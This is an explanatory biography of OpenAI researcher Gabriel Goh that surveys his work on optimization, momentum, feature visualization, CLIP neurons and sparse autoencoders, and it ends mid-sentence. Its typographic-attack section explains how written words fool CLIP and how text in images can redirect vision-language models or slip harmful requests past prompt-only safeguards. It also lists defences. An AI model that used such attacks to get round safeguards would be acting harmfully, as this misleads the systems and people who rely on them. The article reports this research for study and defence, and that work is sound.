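# Gabriel Goh: from optimization to neural network interpretability and image generation

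## Career and training in optimization

Gabriel Goh is a researcher at OpenAI who trained as a mathematician in optimization, the study of how to find the inputs that minimize a function. Goh later worked on systems that generate images from text and on interpretability, research into what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its output.

Goh began graduate work at the University of British Columbia, then moved to the University of California, Davis, where he earned a doctorate in mathematics with the thesis *Optimization with Costly Subgradients* (2017). Michael Friedlander supervised him at both universities. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists the same degree, year, title and adviser.

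In these years Goh also published work on a personal site, including experiments with images in 2016 and an essay on "thought vectors", the lists of numbers in which a network encodes its input. A longer interactive article, *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), appeared in Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Chris Olah, one of Distill's editors, led the Clarity team, the interpretability group at OpenAI in which Goh later worked. Goh may have joined OpenAI in 2019, but the only source for that year is *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed* (2026), a post on a website that promotes one of the company's image models. The date is compatible with ML Anthology's *Goh, Gabriel*, which lists twelve Distill pieces from 2020 and 2021 that Goh wrote with Olah and others. Goh later worked on image generation, and OpenAI's *new chatgpt images is here* credits Goh as research lead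 for GPT Image 1.5, released in December 2025.

A brief search turned up no interview, talk or post in which Goh speaks about AI risk, alignment or governance.

### Networks, neurons and training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units, usually called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output for a given input is the neuron's activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses, and the activations of the last layer give a score for each possible label.

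Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights and a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are wrong. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the training data, so in practice engineers estimate it from a small random sample at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

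Most of Goh's graduate work concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any point lower than everything around it is also the lowest point overall. The loss of a neural network has no such guarantee. Working with convex problems makes it possible to prove how fast an optimization method converges.

### The graduate papers

In *Tail bounds for stochastic approximation* (2013), Friedlander and Goh bounded the probability that a run of stochastic gradient descent ends up far from where exact gradients would have led. Runs on the same problem follow different paths because their random samples differ. Earlier theory mostly described the average over all possible runs, which is less useful to someone who runs the method only once, for a limited number of steps.

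Their argument starts from the gap between the current value of the function and the lowest possible value. With exact gradients, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ at every step. Errors in the gradient add an excess, which is at most a weighted sum of the squared errors, with each error's weight falling by the factor ρ at every later step. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the excess is larger than ε, but this bound falls only in proportion to 1/ε, and Friedlander and Goh judged it too weak to be informative about a finite run. By working with exponentials of the squared errors, they obtained bounds that fall exponentially in ε. If the sample size grows during the run so that the errors shrink fast enough, the stochastic method matches the convergence rate of the exact one with overwhelming probability.

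The theorem's constants are loose. The factor ρ equals 40τ²/(1 + 40τ²), where τ is at least 1 and measures how badly behaved the problem is. The guaranteed shrinkage is therefore at most 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent, per step, even on a problem that exact gradient descent would solve in one step. The theorem establishes what kind of convergence to expect but is of little use for predicting the number of steps.

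*Efficient evaluation of scaled proximal operators* (Friedlander and Goh, 2016) addresses a different computational burden, the work needed for each step of a proximal method. Many model-fitting problems add a smooth loss to a penalty with kinks. A common penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and its kink at zero tends to push many weights to exactly zero. Because the penalty has no gradient at a kink, the proximal method takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then solves a side problem to find a point that makes the penalty small while staying close to where the step landed. With ordinary distance, the side problem is often trivial, but the method is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Measuring distance with a matrix that approximates the curvature reduces the number of steps but makes each side problem hard, so the work,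 as Goh admits in the thesis, has merely moved "from one place to another".

The remedy covers a broad family of penalties, the quadratic-support functions, each of which is the maximum of a linear expression over a region with a simple description. Friedlander and Goh replaced the side problem with its dual, a companion problem whose solution yields the solution to the original. The dual minimizes a quadratic function under simple constraints, and can be solved by an interior-point method, which approaches the answer from inside the permitted region. When the penalty and the matrix have the right structure, computing time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. *ConicIP.jl* (Friedlander and Goh, 2016) describes the solver that the pair released in August 2016 for problems of this form. They wrote it in Julia, a language for numerical computing, and let users supply their own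 code for the most computationally demanding internal routines, where knowledge of a problem's structure saves the most work.

*Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016), which Goh wrote with Andrew Cotter and Maya Gupta of Google and other colleagues, deals with practical goals that a classifier often has to meet besides low error on the training set. A lender may have to satisfy the 80 per cent rule in US law, under which certain decisions must favour one group at least 80 per cent as often as another. A company replacing a working model may want low churn, meaning that the new model changes few of the old one's decisions. Low churn reduces the cost of labelling examples to compare the models. Suppose the old model is 70 per cent accurate and the new one 75 per cent. If they disagree on only 5 per cent of cases, and the new model is right in all of them, a dozen or so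 labelled examples are enough to show that it is better. If they disagree on 55 per cent, it takes closer to 1,000.

Each of these goals depends on the proportion of positive predictions on some dataset, so a user can write it as a constraint on training. This proportion changes in jumps as the model's weights change, so it has no useful gradient. Goh and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp, a straight slope from 0 to 1. Because the ramp is not convex either, their algorithm replaces it with a convex upper bound that touches it at the current solution, minimizes the bound, and repeats from the new solution. No round can make the result worse, though the final answer depends on the starting point. Within a round, the algorithm gives each constraint a multiplier and trains a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on examples reweighted to match. Practitioners had often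 chosen such example weights by trial and error, but with this method they choose an easily understood target, such as 80 per cent, and the algorithm finds the weights.

The first test was to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. About six times as many men as women in the data did. The constrained classifier was more accurate than an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues at every level of fairness that both could reach, and it reached levels that the earlier method could not. The second test used a proprietary Google problem of deciding whether to show users an interface element. There, the constrained classifier reduced churn without losing accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier with a shifted threshold. When it made randomized predictions, as the theory assumes, churn matched its target almost perfectly on the training examples but less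 well on held-out ones, probably because the model, which had 30,000 parameters, had overfitted. Ordinary yes-or-no predictions worked better in practice, although the theory gives weaker guarantees for them.

The common theme of these projects in the thesis is that exact gradient information takes a lot of computation, but approximations of controllable quality take much less. (A subgradient, the term in the thesis's title, extends the gradient to functions with kinks.) The thesis also develops a cutting-plane method from the collaboration with Cotter and Gupta. Cutting-plane methods generalize the trick of finding a number by repeatedly halving an interval. Each gradient rules out everything on one side of a plane, and a cut through the centre of gravity of the remaining region removes at least 37 per cent of its volume. Goh's version is for problems in which computing each gradient requires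 solving another optimization problem. It stops that inner calculation early and uses the resulting upper and lower bounds as two separate cuts. Cutting-plane methods slow down badly as the number of variables grows. The speed of gradient descent depends instead on how unevenly the function curves, which is the subject of the Distill article.

### Why momentum speeds up gradient descent

Let w stand for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and α for the step size. Plain gradient descent is the rule wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ). Momentum adds a running total of past gradients, z:

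zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the influence of old gradients declines. At β = 0 the rule is plain gradient descent. At β = 0.99, a gradient from 100 steps back keeps 37 per cent of its original weight. The usual explanation compares the method to a heavy ball that rolls downhill and keeps its speed through bumps and narrow valleys. *Why Momentum Really Works* presents this picture as correct but limited, and replaces it with an exact calculation on the convex quadratic f(w) = ½wᵀAw − bᵀw, where the matrix A describes the curvature.

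With two weights, this function is a bowl whose contour lines are ellipses. The axes of the ellipses are the eigenvectors of A, the directions in which A stretches vectors without turning them. The eigenvalue λ of each axis is the amount of stretching, and a large λ means the bowl curves steeply in that direction. When the error, or distance from the minimum, is measured along these axes instead of along the original weights, the slope along axis i is λᵢ times the error along that axis alone. A problem with n interacting weights thus splits into n separate one-variable problems, and in each of them a step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − αλᵢ.

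The error in each direction shrinks only if 1 − αλᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so αλᵢ must lie between 0 and 2. The steepest direction, with eigenvalue λₙ, therefore limits the step size α for all directions, which makes the steps far too short for the shallowest direction, with eigenvalue λ₁. The best step size is α = 2/(λ₁ + λₙ), at which these two directions converge equally slowly. Each step then multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λₙ/λ₁ is the condition number. Gradient descent reaches the bottom of a perfectly round bowl in one step because κ = 1, but in a long, narrow valley κ is large and the factor is close to 1.

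In the article's example of fitting a polynomial to data, the directions that converge last are also the most sensitive to noise. Stopping early leaves them mostly unfitted, which often gives a model that does better on new data.

With momentum, the problem still splits into separate directions, but each direction now has two quantities, the error and its velocity, and a two-by-two matrix updates both. The eigenvalues of that matrix determine how fast the error shrinks. Their product is β, so when they are complex, which makes the error oscillate as it decays, each has magnitude √β whatever the step size. (A footnote in the article mistakenly gives 2√β.) The permitted range widens to 0 < αλᵢ < 2 + 2β, so the step size can nearly double. Goh compares the motion to a weight on a spring, which bounces for a long time if there is too little friction and returns to rest slowly if there is too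 much. The critical value, β = (1 − √(αλᵢ))², multiplies the error by 1 − √(αλᵢ) at each step, whereas gradient descent would multiply it by 1 − αλᵢ. If αλᵢ is 0.01, the factor is 0.9 with momentum and 0.99 with gradient descent.

This setting suits only one direction. The best α and β for the whole range of eigenvalues give a rate of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), which is the formula for gradient descent with κ replaced by its square root.

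When κ = 100, each step without momentum multiplies the error by 99/101, or about 0.980, so cutting the error a millionfold takes about 691 steps. With momentum the factor is 9/11, or about 0.818, which gives about 69 steps. That estimate is somewhat low because it uses only the long-run rate. At the best settings, the two eigenvalues coincide in the extreme directions, and the error there decays like 0.818ᵏ times a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps k. Starting with zero velocity, the full formula gives 83 steps in the shallowest direction and 95 in the steepest, which is still about one-seventh as many as without momentum. In practice nobody knows λ₁ and λₙ, and the article's advice for badly conditioned problems is to set β close to 1 and then use the largest step size that still converges.

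No method of the same type can beat this rate in the worst case. The proof, which the article adapts from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, uses a function whose variables form a long chain, each linked only to its neighbours. If all the variables start at zero, a method that moves only along gradients it has already computed can make at most one more of them nonzero per step. After k steps, every variable beyond the kth is still zero, while the correct value of the next one is ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ⁺¹, so the error is at least that large. The limit applies to momentum and to Adam, a popular method for training networks that rescales the step for each weight separately. Reformulating the problem can still make κ smaller, which is the purpose of the curvature matrix in the paper on proximal operators.

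Unlike the quadratic model, the loss of a real network is not convex, and its curvature changes as the weights move. The directions are therefore independent only approximately and only near a given point, so the article offers the quadratic as a model of momentum's local behaviour. The optimal formulas for α and β do not carry over directly, because there is no fixed λ₁ or λₙ to put into them. According to a footnote, momentum can fail to converge even on some convex functions.

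The calculation also assumes exact gradients. To model stochastic ones, Goh adds independent random noise to the quadratic and finds a trade-off that is absent from the noiseless theory. A smaller step size reduces the error due to noise but slows convergence, and more momentum makes the noise accumulate. Momentum still helps early in training, when the gradient is larger than the noise, but its advantage shrinks later as the noise dominates. Goh cites earlier work by Ilya Sutskever and colleagues suggesting that the early phase matters more in machine learning, which would explain why momentum remains competitive for training networks despite the noise.

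## Finding out what single neurons respond to

Training keeps the data fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization does the reverse: it keeps the weights of a trained network fixed and changes the input until it becomes an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure for image classifiers. It usually starts from random noise. The researcher computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and moves the image a small step along it. If a(x) is the activation for image x and η is the step size, each step is

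xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇a(xₜ)

This is gradient descent with a plus sign in place of the minus.

In this plain form the method mostly produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but do not occur in photographs. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step suppresses these patterns. A stronger remedy is to add a second network, a generator G, that turns a list of numbers z, called its input code, into a realistic picture. Each gradient step then changes the code instead of the pixels, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η∇a(G(zₜ)), so every result is a picture that the generator can produce. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

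### Goh's experiment with a pornography filter

In October 2016, while still a doctoral student, Goh applied the generator method to open_nsfw. Yahoo had released this network a month earlier to score how unsuitable an image is for the workplace. According to Active Archives' *NSFW “dreams”*, the filter covers only pornography. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Goh used a generator trained on unrelated photographs to find which images the filter scored highest and lowest.

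Random input codes gave pictures that looked like abstract art and had low scores. Raising the score as far as possible produced clearly pornographic images. The images that scored safest all showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery, though lowering the score might have produced anything without nudity.

Goh found the reason one layer before the output, where one neuron responds to pornography and another to safe images. If their activations are p and s, the score is eᵖ/(eᵖ + eˢ) = 1/(1 + eˢ⁻ᵖ), which depends only on the difference between p and s. An image can therefore score low because it contains nothing pornographic, or because it strongly excites the "safe" neuron.

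Goh concluded that the scenery probably came from the safe examples in the training data. If many of them were landscapes, the network could reduce its error by treating hills and streams as evidence that an image was safe. The generator alone probably doesn't explain the scenery, because its random output did not look like landscapes. Outsiders cannot easily check Goh's inference because Yahoo's Mahadeokar and Pesavento did not release the training images when they announced the filter.

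Goh then combined the filter with a second network, which recognizes places, and increased the activation of neurons in both at once. This produced images of beaches, canyons and concerts that look innocent at first glance but contain explicit shapes. The filter scored most of them 0.9 or higher.

### Features and circuits

OpenAI's Clarity team applied feature visualization to the whole of InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The results appeared in Distill in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles called Circuits. In the opening essay, *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata, Goh and others proposed that researchers study networks by examining single neurons and the connections between them, as biologists study cells.

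The essay presents three claims as speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can read from the weights what a circuit computes. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, such as curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers. They also acknowledged that some neurons respond to unrelated concepts, a problem that later led researchers to sparse autoencoders.

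Nobody on the team had expected some of the features. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. In a four-layer circuit for dog heads, neurons for left-facing heads and neurons for right-facing heads inhibit each other, and later neurons combine the two to respond to heads facing either way.

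According to the contribution notes, Olah wrote most of the essay's text and made the first attempts, in 2018, to explain neurons through their weights. Goh extended that work, described the mechanisms behind several neurons and discovered the first "motif", a pattern that recurs across circuits. In this motif, negative weights make a neuron more specialized. ML Anthology also lists Goh as a co-author of later Circuits articles with Voss, Schubert, Cammarata and others, on subjects such as high-low frequency detectors and ways of visualizing weights.

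### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Ten neurons in an early layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

One neuron responds to an arch, like the top of a circle. The layer before it contains simpler curve detectors, including one for arches, which connects to the later neuron through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive weights in this grid form an arch, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron's activation therefore rises when short pieces of curve along the arch run in the right direction. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation, a bowl, have negative weights at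 those points and so reduce the activation. The next neuron in the family responds most to a slightly rotated curve, and its pattern of weights is rotated too.

This account is slightly simplified. The grid combines two successive sets of weights and leaves out a step between them that sets negative values to zero. The neuron also has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

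Studying a hand-picked neuron through only the images that excite it most can mislead, because those images may be untypical or may have something else in common. Many of the images that most excited one of the ten neurons, for instance, were of clocks. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested that neuron across its whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of the opposite orientation, without seeing how each one affected the neuron. Strong activations came reliably from curves.

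Most images that excite the neuron do so only weakly, though. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they visualized what had excited the neuron in the images labelled as unrelated to curves, and often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This check is less independent than the blind labelling because it uses feature visualization again.

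With artificial drawings, the team could vary one property at a time. Some simple curves raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded more strongly as a sharp angle became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The hardest test was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how the original works. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a striking image, since a network built from a wrong account would probably not have responded this way.

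Cammarata and Olah did most of this research. Goh wrote the code for an application that uses the neurons to trace curves in pictures, contributed to the text of *Curve Detectors*, and helped discover many of the techniques for studying circuits.

The team expected to understand the ten neurons in a week, but the work took months, and it gives little indication of how many of the network's other neurons are as clear. Even this family, the best studied, turned out to be incomplete. *Curve Detectors* reports gaps in the range of orientations, partly filled by neurons that respond to two different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors in those gaps, which were not apparent from single neurons.

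### How CLIP learns from captions

Goh helped develop CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. While InceptionV1 learned from a fixed list of labels, CLIP learned from about 400 million images on the internet and the text that accompanied them. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length.

At each training step, CLIP receives a batch of image–caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. Let uᵢ be the vector for image i and vⱼ the vector for caption j, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product uᵢ·vⱼ is larger the more closely the two vectors align. The loss for image i is

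−log [exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a scaling factor that is also adjusted during training. This loss is small only if the image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch. A corresponding loss compares each caption with all the images, and gradient descent lowers the average of the two. Because the loss depends on contrasts between right and wrong pairs, researchers call this contrastive training.

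After training, CLIP can sort images into categories it was never trained to sort. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

### Neurons for people, emotions and regions

Captions often mention who is in a picture, where it was taken and what mood it conveys, so a network that matches images to captions benefits from recognizing all three. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues reported that CLIP's image network contains multimodal neurons, each of which responds to one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or written text. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded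 to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

According to the contribution notes for the multimodal neurons article, Goh was the research lead and the first to discover these neurons. Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the images that most excited each neuron. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) called Goh OpenAI's lead researcher on Clarity, but the notes describe only Goh's role in the multimodal neurons article.

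The team studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, concentrating on a medium-sized model with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations, at the images that activated it most, and at the English words that activated it most when written out as pictures. They then labeled neurons and grouped them by hand into families.

Many neurons respond to a concept in several forms, which ordinary feature visualization tends to jumble together or reduce to one. Goh therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a theme such as faces, logos or text. It first trains a simple classifier, with weights w, to recognize the theme from the activations g(x) of an earlier layer. It then maximizes

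f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where f turns those activations into the activation of the chosen neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The added term rewards activations that fit the theme, while the gradient inside it filters out those that do not affect the neuron.

The team hand-picked the neurons displayed in the article, so they also checked a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent mixed several concepts, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. The sample suggests that interpretable neurons are not rare exceptions, but the same researchers proposed the labels and made the judgements.

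They studied a few neurons more closely. Every CLIP model they examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. For one of these neurons, Cammarata labelled about 650 images that covered its full range of activations, again without seeing the activations. More than 90 per cent of the images that excited it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, and negatively to Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The labelling did not measure how often pictures of Trump excite the neuron strongly, so the team also measured its response to photographs of Trump and ten other public figures. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognizes, and represents them with combinations of neurons instead.

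Dozens of neurons in CLIP respond to emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". To see how CLIP handles emotions that have no neuron of their own, Goh and colleagues approximated the match between an image and a text as xᵀWy, leaving out the scaling, where x is the vector of image-side activations, y is the text vector and W is a fixed matrix. Wy therefore gives each image neuron a weight for that text. For "bored", the main neurons were those for relaxed and grumpy. For each such emotion, the team raised the top neuron's activation on a blank image and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. The published combinations are neater than the raw results because the researchers removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters.

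Region neurons respond to place names, landscapes, clothing and faces, and many respond to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. They make up about 4 per cent of the layer by a conservative count and up to 8 per cent by a looser one. A neuron's strongest responses don't fully show what it responds to. An East Africa neuron, for example, responds most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are far more common, seem to depend mainly on people's ethnicity.

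Several neurons had learned offensive associations. One responds to written words such as "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". The team compared CLIP's image vectors for pictures of single words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims" (1 means identical directions), the highest for any word that did not contain "terror". An immigration neuron responds to Latin America, and OpenAI reported another neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. CLIP's representation of "confident" includes the neuron for overweight people. These associations show where to test CLIP for bias, though they do not prove that it treats people unfairly in a given use.

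Neuron labels also leave out some of what CLIP has learned. OpenAI noted that CLIP can often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but the team found no neuron for the city and no clear combination of neurons for "California" and "city".

### When written words override the picture

If one neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing the name on something else might fool the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing this, and Chelsea Voss carried out the tests. They called the method a typographic attack. It needs only a pen and paper, but Voss automated it by printing a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations then labelled the photographs. Without the added text, it had labelled 74.2 per cent of images correctly. An attack succeeded if the target label became the classifier's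 first choice only after the text was added.

| Text added | Target label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* had a success rate of 97 per cent. With "pizza" printed on a photograph of a chihuahua, the score for pizza was 83.7 per cent and the score for chihuahua fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent. Three of the four attack texts in the table do not appear in their target labels. The team found such texts by looking for neurons that respond both to an object and to related words, so the success of the attacks supports the team's account of those neurons.

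The researchers selected texts that worked, so the rates do not measure how often an arbitrary word would mislead CLIP. A wrong label also does not prove that CLIP failed to detect the dog, because the test allows only one answer and the picture does contain the word "pizza". However, a system that acts on the first label makes the same error whether or not CLIP detected the dog.

Newer models still make these mistakes. *SCAM* (2025) introduced a set of photographs with misleading handwritten words, along with matching photographs without the words and versions with the words added digitally. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the same problem in household robots, reports that the misleading words reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent across 99 vision-language models, which take both images and text. That result predates the leading models of late 2026. The problem persists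 partly because many vision-language models use CLIP to process images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that irrelevant text still misled several recent models of this kind. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes both CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, as vulnerable.

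In models that follow instructions, text inside an image can cause more than a wrong label. *QuISE* (2026) reviews attacks that use such text to give the model a new task, or to get a harmful request past safeguards that check only the text prompt.

Some defences build on the study of circuits. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the errors to attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, in the later layers of CLIP models. These heads pass information about written text to the vector that summarizes the image. Switching them off improved accuracy by up to 22.06 per cent on ImageNet photographs with misleading words, and reduced it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary ones. This requires no retraining but makes the models worse at reading, so it suits only uses where recognizing text matters less than resisting manipulation. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings* instead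 makes the image network accept written instructions. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust, and other instructions could still direct it to read.

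## Splitting activations into sparse parts

Some of CLIP's neurons mix several concepts, and some concepts have no neuron of their own. In such cases, a concept may correspond to a direction across many neurons. Goh had explored this idea years earlier in the post *Decoding The Thought Vector*. Both *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) date the post to 2016.

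### A short list from a long dictionary

The post starts from a known trick with networks that encode faces as vectors. Averaging the vectors of several smiling faces gives a "smile vector", and adding it to the vector of another face makes that face smile. Goh conjectured that the whole activation vector is a sum of such directions, called atoms:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ = Da

Here x is an activation vector with m entries, and the atoms d₁ to dₙ are the columns of a dictionary D. At most k of the coefficients a₁ to aₙ are nonzero, where k is small. Goh compares the atoms to tags such as "sunglasses" or "facial hair". Each image has a few tags from a long list, and which tags it has matters more than their exact strengths.

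If all the atoms were at right angles to each other, the dot product of x with an atom of length 1 would give that atom's coefficient exactly. However, vectors with m entries allow at most m directions at right angles. A dictionary can have more atoms than this if each vector uses only a few of them. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k atoms, gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. If no 2k atoms in the dictionary can cancel this way, each vector has at most one such list, even when n is much larger than m.

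Goh first collects the network's activation vectors for its training data and learns a dictionary from them with k-SVD, which alternates between finding a sparse list of coefficients for every vector and adjusting the atoms, one at a time, to reduce the remaining error. Orthogonal matching pursuit then decomposes any vector, including one from a new image. It picks the atom with the largest dot product, ignoring the sign, then repeatedly adds the atom that best matches what is left over, refitting the coefficients of all the chosen atoms each time. Both algorithms are heuristics and may not find the best answer.

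This can go wrong with three atoms of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, so that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. If only one atom is active, its coefficient can be recovered exactly, because the three atoms lie along different lines. If two can be active, the vector d₁ + d₂ is ambiguous, because it equals −d₃. Its dot products with the atoms are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so matching pursuit picks d₃ with a coefficient of −1 and stops, because the fit is perfect even though the atom is wrong. Forbidding negative coefficients removes the problem, because every point in the plane then has only one description that uses at most two atoms.

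Researchers at Anthropic later studied the same kind of storage under the name superposition. According to their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, superposition can arise naturally in training if the features useful to a network are rare in its data. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one of their tests, in which a very small network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

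### Faces and captions

Goh first tried the method on a variational autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities. This kind of network compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from it. A sparse sum of atoms reproduced most faces fairly well. The first few atoms gave a generic face, and later ones added the details that made it recognizable. Single atoms changed the angle of the head, the lighting, the facial hair or the shape of the forehead. Goh also searched the training set for images that shared an atom and found groups such as faces lit from the front and people in sunglasses.

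The second test was NeuralTalk2, which uses one network to turn a photograph into a vector and another to turn the vector into a caption. Goh used the atoms to investigate why captions omitted things. For a picture of a keyboard with Lego figures, the caption mentioned only computer equipment. The vector contained atoms for a keyboard and for skateboarders, and Goh took the second to be how the system represented the figures. Apparently the image network had detected the figures but the language network had left them out of the caption. Goh got a similar result by combining the statue atom with others. The language network described a statue of a man riding a horse instead of a statue on a snowboard, perhaps because its training data had no statues on snowboards.

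The coefficients for faces were both positive and negative, and Goh showed separate pictures for the positive and negative versions of the atoms. The coefficients for captions were mostly positive. Goh's explanation is that NeuralTalk2's vectors are the output of a function that never returns negative values, so atoms can only add to one another. This makes it less likely that one atom with a negative coefficient will be mistaken for two others, as happens in the three-atom example.

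These results are suggestive, but Goh chose the examples, wrote the labels and did not measure how many atoms had a clear meaning. Some atoms behaved oddly. One seemed to count objects up to four but also turned "airplanes" into "knives", and Goh could not find a reason why.

Goh ends the post by asking whether the sparse structure comes from the data or the network's design, whether it exists in every layer, and whether it is the true form of the data or only an approximation. It was also unclear how a decoder reads the atoms, though an earlier hypothesis was that it performs a step of sparse coding itself. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* tested this kind of decomposition on sentences, alongside networks trained to be sparse from the start. One of its arguments for sparse training is that a dense vector is less likely to be easy to decompose afterwards.

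### Sparse autoencoders at the scale of GPT-4

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary by gradient descent. Gao, Goh and their colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from the residual streams of two language models, GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The residual stream has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer of the model takes these vectors as input and adds to them.

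The encoder turns a vector x into a long list z, and the decoder rebuilds x from it:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The columns of W_dec correspond to Goh's atoms, and the entries of z, called latents, are their coefficients. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so one matrix multiplication replaces the step-by-step search of matching pursuit. The released code also removes negative entries, though this made no visible difference to training because the k largest are almost always positive. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

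Earlier sparse autoencoders let any number of latents be active and added a penalty of λ times the sum of their values, the same kinked penalty Goh used in his graduate work. This penalty makes every active latent too small. If the correct coefficient for a single atom is a, minimizing (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for better values. On average, the values rose in the older autoencoders but not in those with TopK. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of active latents, k, directly instead of adjusting λ until few enough are active. Makhzani and Frey introduced TopK in 2013.

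Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents were dead, meaning that they had not activated in 10 million tokens. A dead latent never enters the top k, so it gets no gradient that could revive it. Gao and colleagues therefore started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and added a second loss, AuxK. This loss trains the most strongly excited dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂. AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the compute needed for training.

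The reconstruction error fell predictably as the autoencoders grew. For GPT-4, with n latents of which k are active, the team fitted

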